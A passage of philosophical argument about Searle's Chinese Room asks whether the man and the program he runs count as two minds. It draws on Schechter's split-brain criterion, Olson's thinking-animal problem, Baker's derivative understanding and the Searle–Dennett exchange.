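On Schechter's criterion, two minds affect each other only through action and perception. Suppose the man notices that the building is on fire. The Chinese respondent won't come to believe it unless someone gives the man a message in Chinese saying so. If a message in Chinese announces a fire that the man hasn't noticed, he may write an urgent reply while feeling calm. Each could warn the other only with the help of a translator. This is how two people interact, so by this criterion there seem to be two minds.

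But one influence doesn't seem to go through the outside world. The man's intention to carry out the next rule helps to produce the respondent's next thought, and no signal has to leave his brain. If a route counts as indirect only when it leaves the nervous system, the man and the respondent interact directly all the time, which would make them one mind. However, Schechter's criterion depends on whether mental states have their characteristic effects on one another, and a belief about breakfast isn't a characteristic effect of an intention to write a certain shape. The man helps to produce the belief roughly as a neuron would, so the criterion still favours two minds.

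That verdict assumes that the respondent's states are mental, which Gottlieb and Fischer's mind-first strategy requires us to establish at the start. The criterion sorts mental states into minds but doesn't determine whether a running program has any, so Cole still has to show that it does.

An octopus's arm passes Carls-Diamante's test for separate minds, but the respondent fails it, because it has no region of the brain to itself and stops thinking whenever the man takes a break. Schechter's requirement that each system be complex enough to think without the other also casts doubt on whether the respondent is a second mind. Cole could answer that the respondent needs a host but not this particular one, since another worker could take over in the middle of a conversation. That seems a fair reply, because a human mind also depends on neurons and we still call it a mind.

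Even if the respondent is a second mind, it might have no experiences. As the encyclopedia notes, one can hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. The man would then have two minds in him but only one subject of experience. The duplication strategy can't show that the respondent is conscious, because we know of no conscious creature that is a physical copy of it.

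### The man and the thinking animal

Because the man and the Chinese respondent would share almost no thoughts, some of the replies to Olson don't carry over to them. Sutton counts one mental life in the chair because the person and the animal think with the same parts. The man and the respondent also think with the same brain, yet the man is looking up symbols while the respondent reminisces about breakfast. Lewis's rule that we count almost identical things as one fails for the same reason, since it would count the two as one because they share the same matter, despite their different thoughts. The encyclopedia quotes David Chalmers, who describes the case as two mental systems with quite different organizations in the same physical space. If he is right, we would have to tell the two minds apart by how the activity in the brain is organized, not by where it happens.

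Baker's idea of derivative possession carries over more easily. One could say that the man understands Chinese derivatively, because he realizes something that understands it in its own right. This is a natural way to put Rapaport's view, and it exposes a weakness in Searle's inference from the man to his parts. In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett defends his claim that he understands English and his brain doesn't, which Searle had compared to insisting that you digest pizza but your stomach doesn't. If understanding is like digestion, a person understands whatever a part of him understands, so a man who understands no Chinese can't contain anything that does. But he would understand Chinese only derivatively through a part, and his ignorance shows only that he doesn't understand it in his own right.

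Understanding Chinese derivatively would be of little use to the man. Baker's animal still lies awake when it derivatively fears dying. But if a sign in Chinese warned of a broken step, the man would walk straight onto it, even if the respondent could have explained the sign. Derivative understanding also doesn't avoid a second mind, because the man can have it only if something else understands Chinese.

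The man can tell that he isn't the Chinese respondent, because he has no idea what its answers mean. He therefore doesn't face Olson's worry that you couldn't know whether you are the person or the animal, since both would have the same evidence.

It is harder to say whom the respondent means by "I". On Schechter's account, each hemisphere's "I" refers to the whole patient because the hemispheres share a body. Hayes asks what would happen if someone asked the respondent, in Chinese, what was in its left trouser pocket. If the man's hand went to his pocket without his knowing why, the respondent would have some use of his body, and there would be some reason to think its "I" refers to the whole human being. In Searle's case, the respondent only receives and produces written symbols. It has no other access to the man's body, so there is little reason to think it is talking about him. Its statements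 about its height and its breakfast would then be false, even if a mind believed them.
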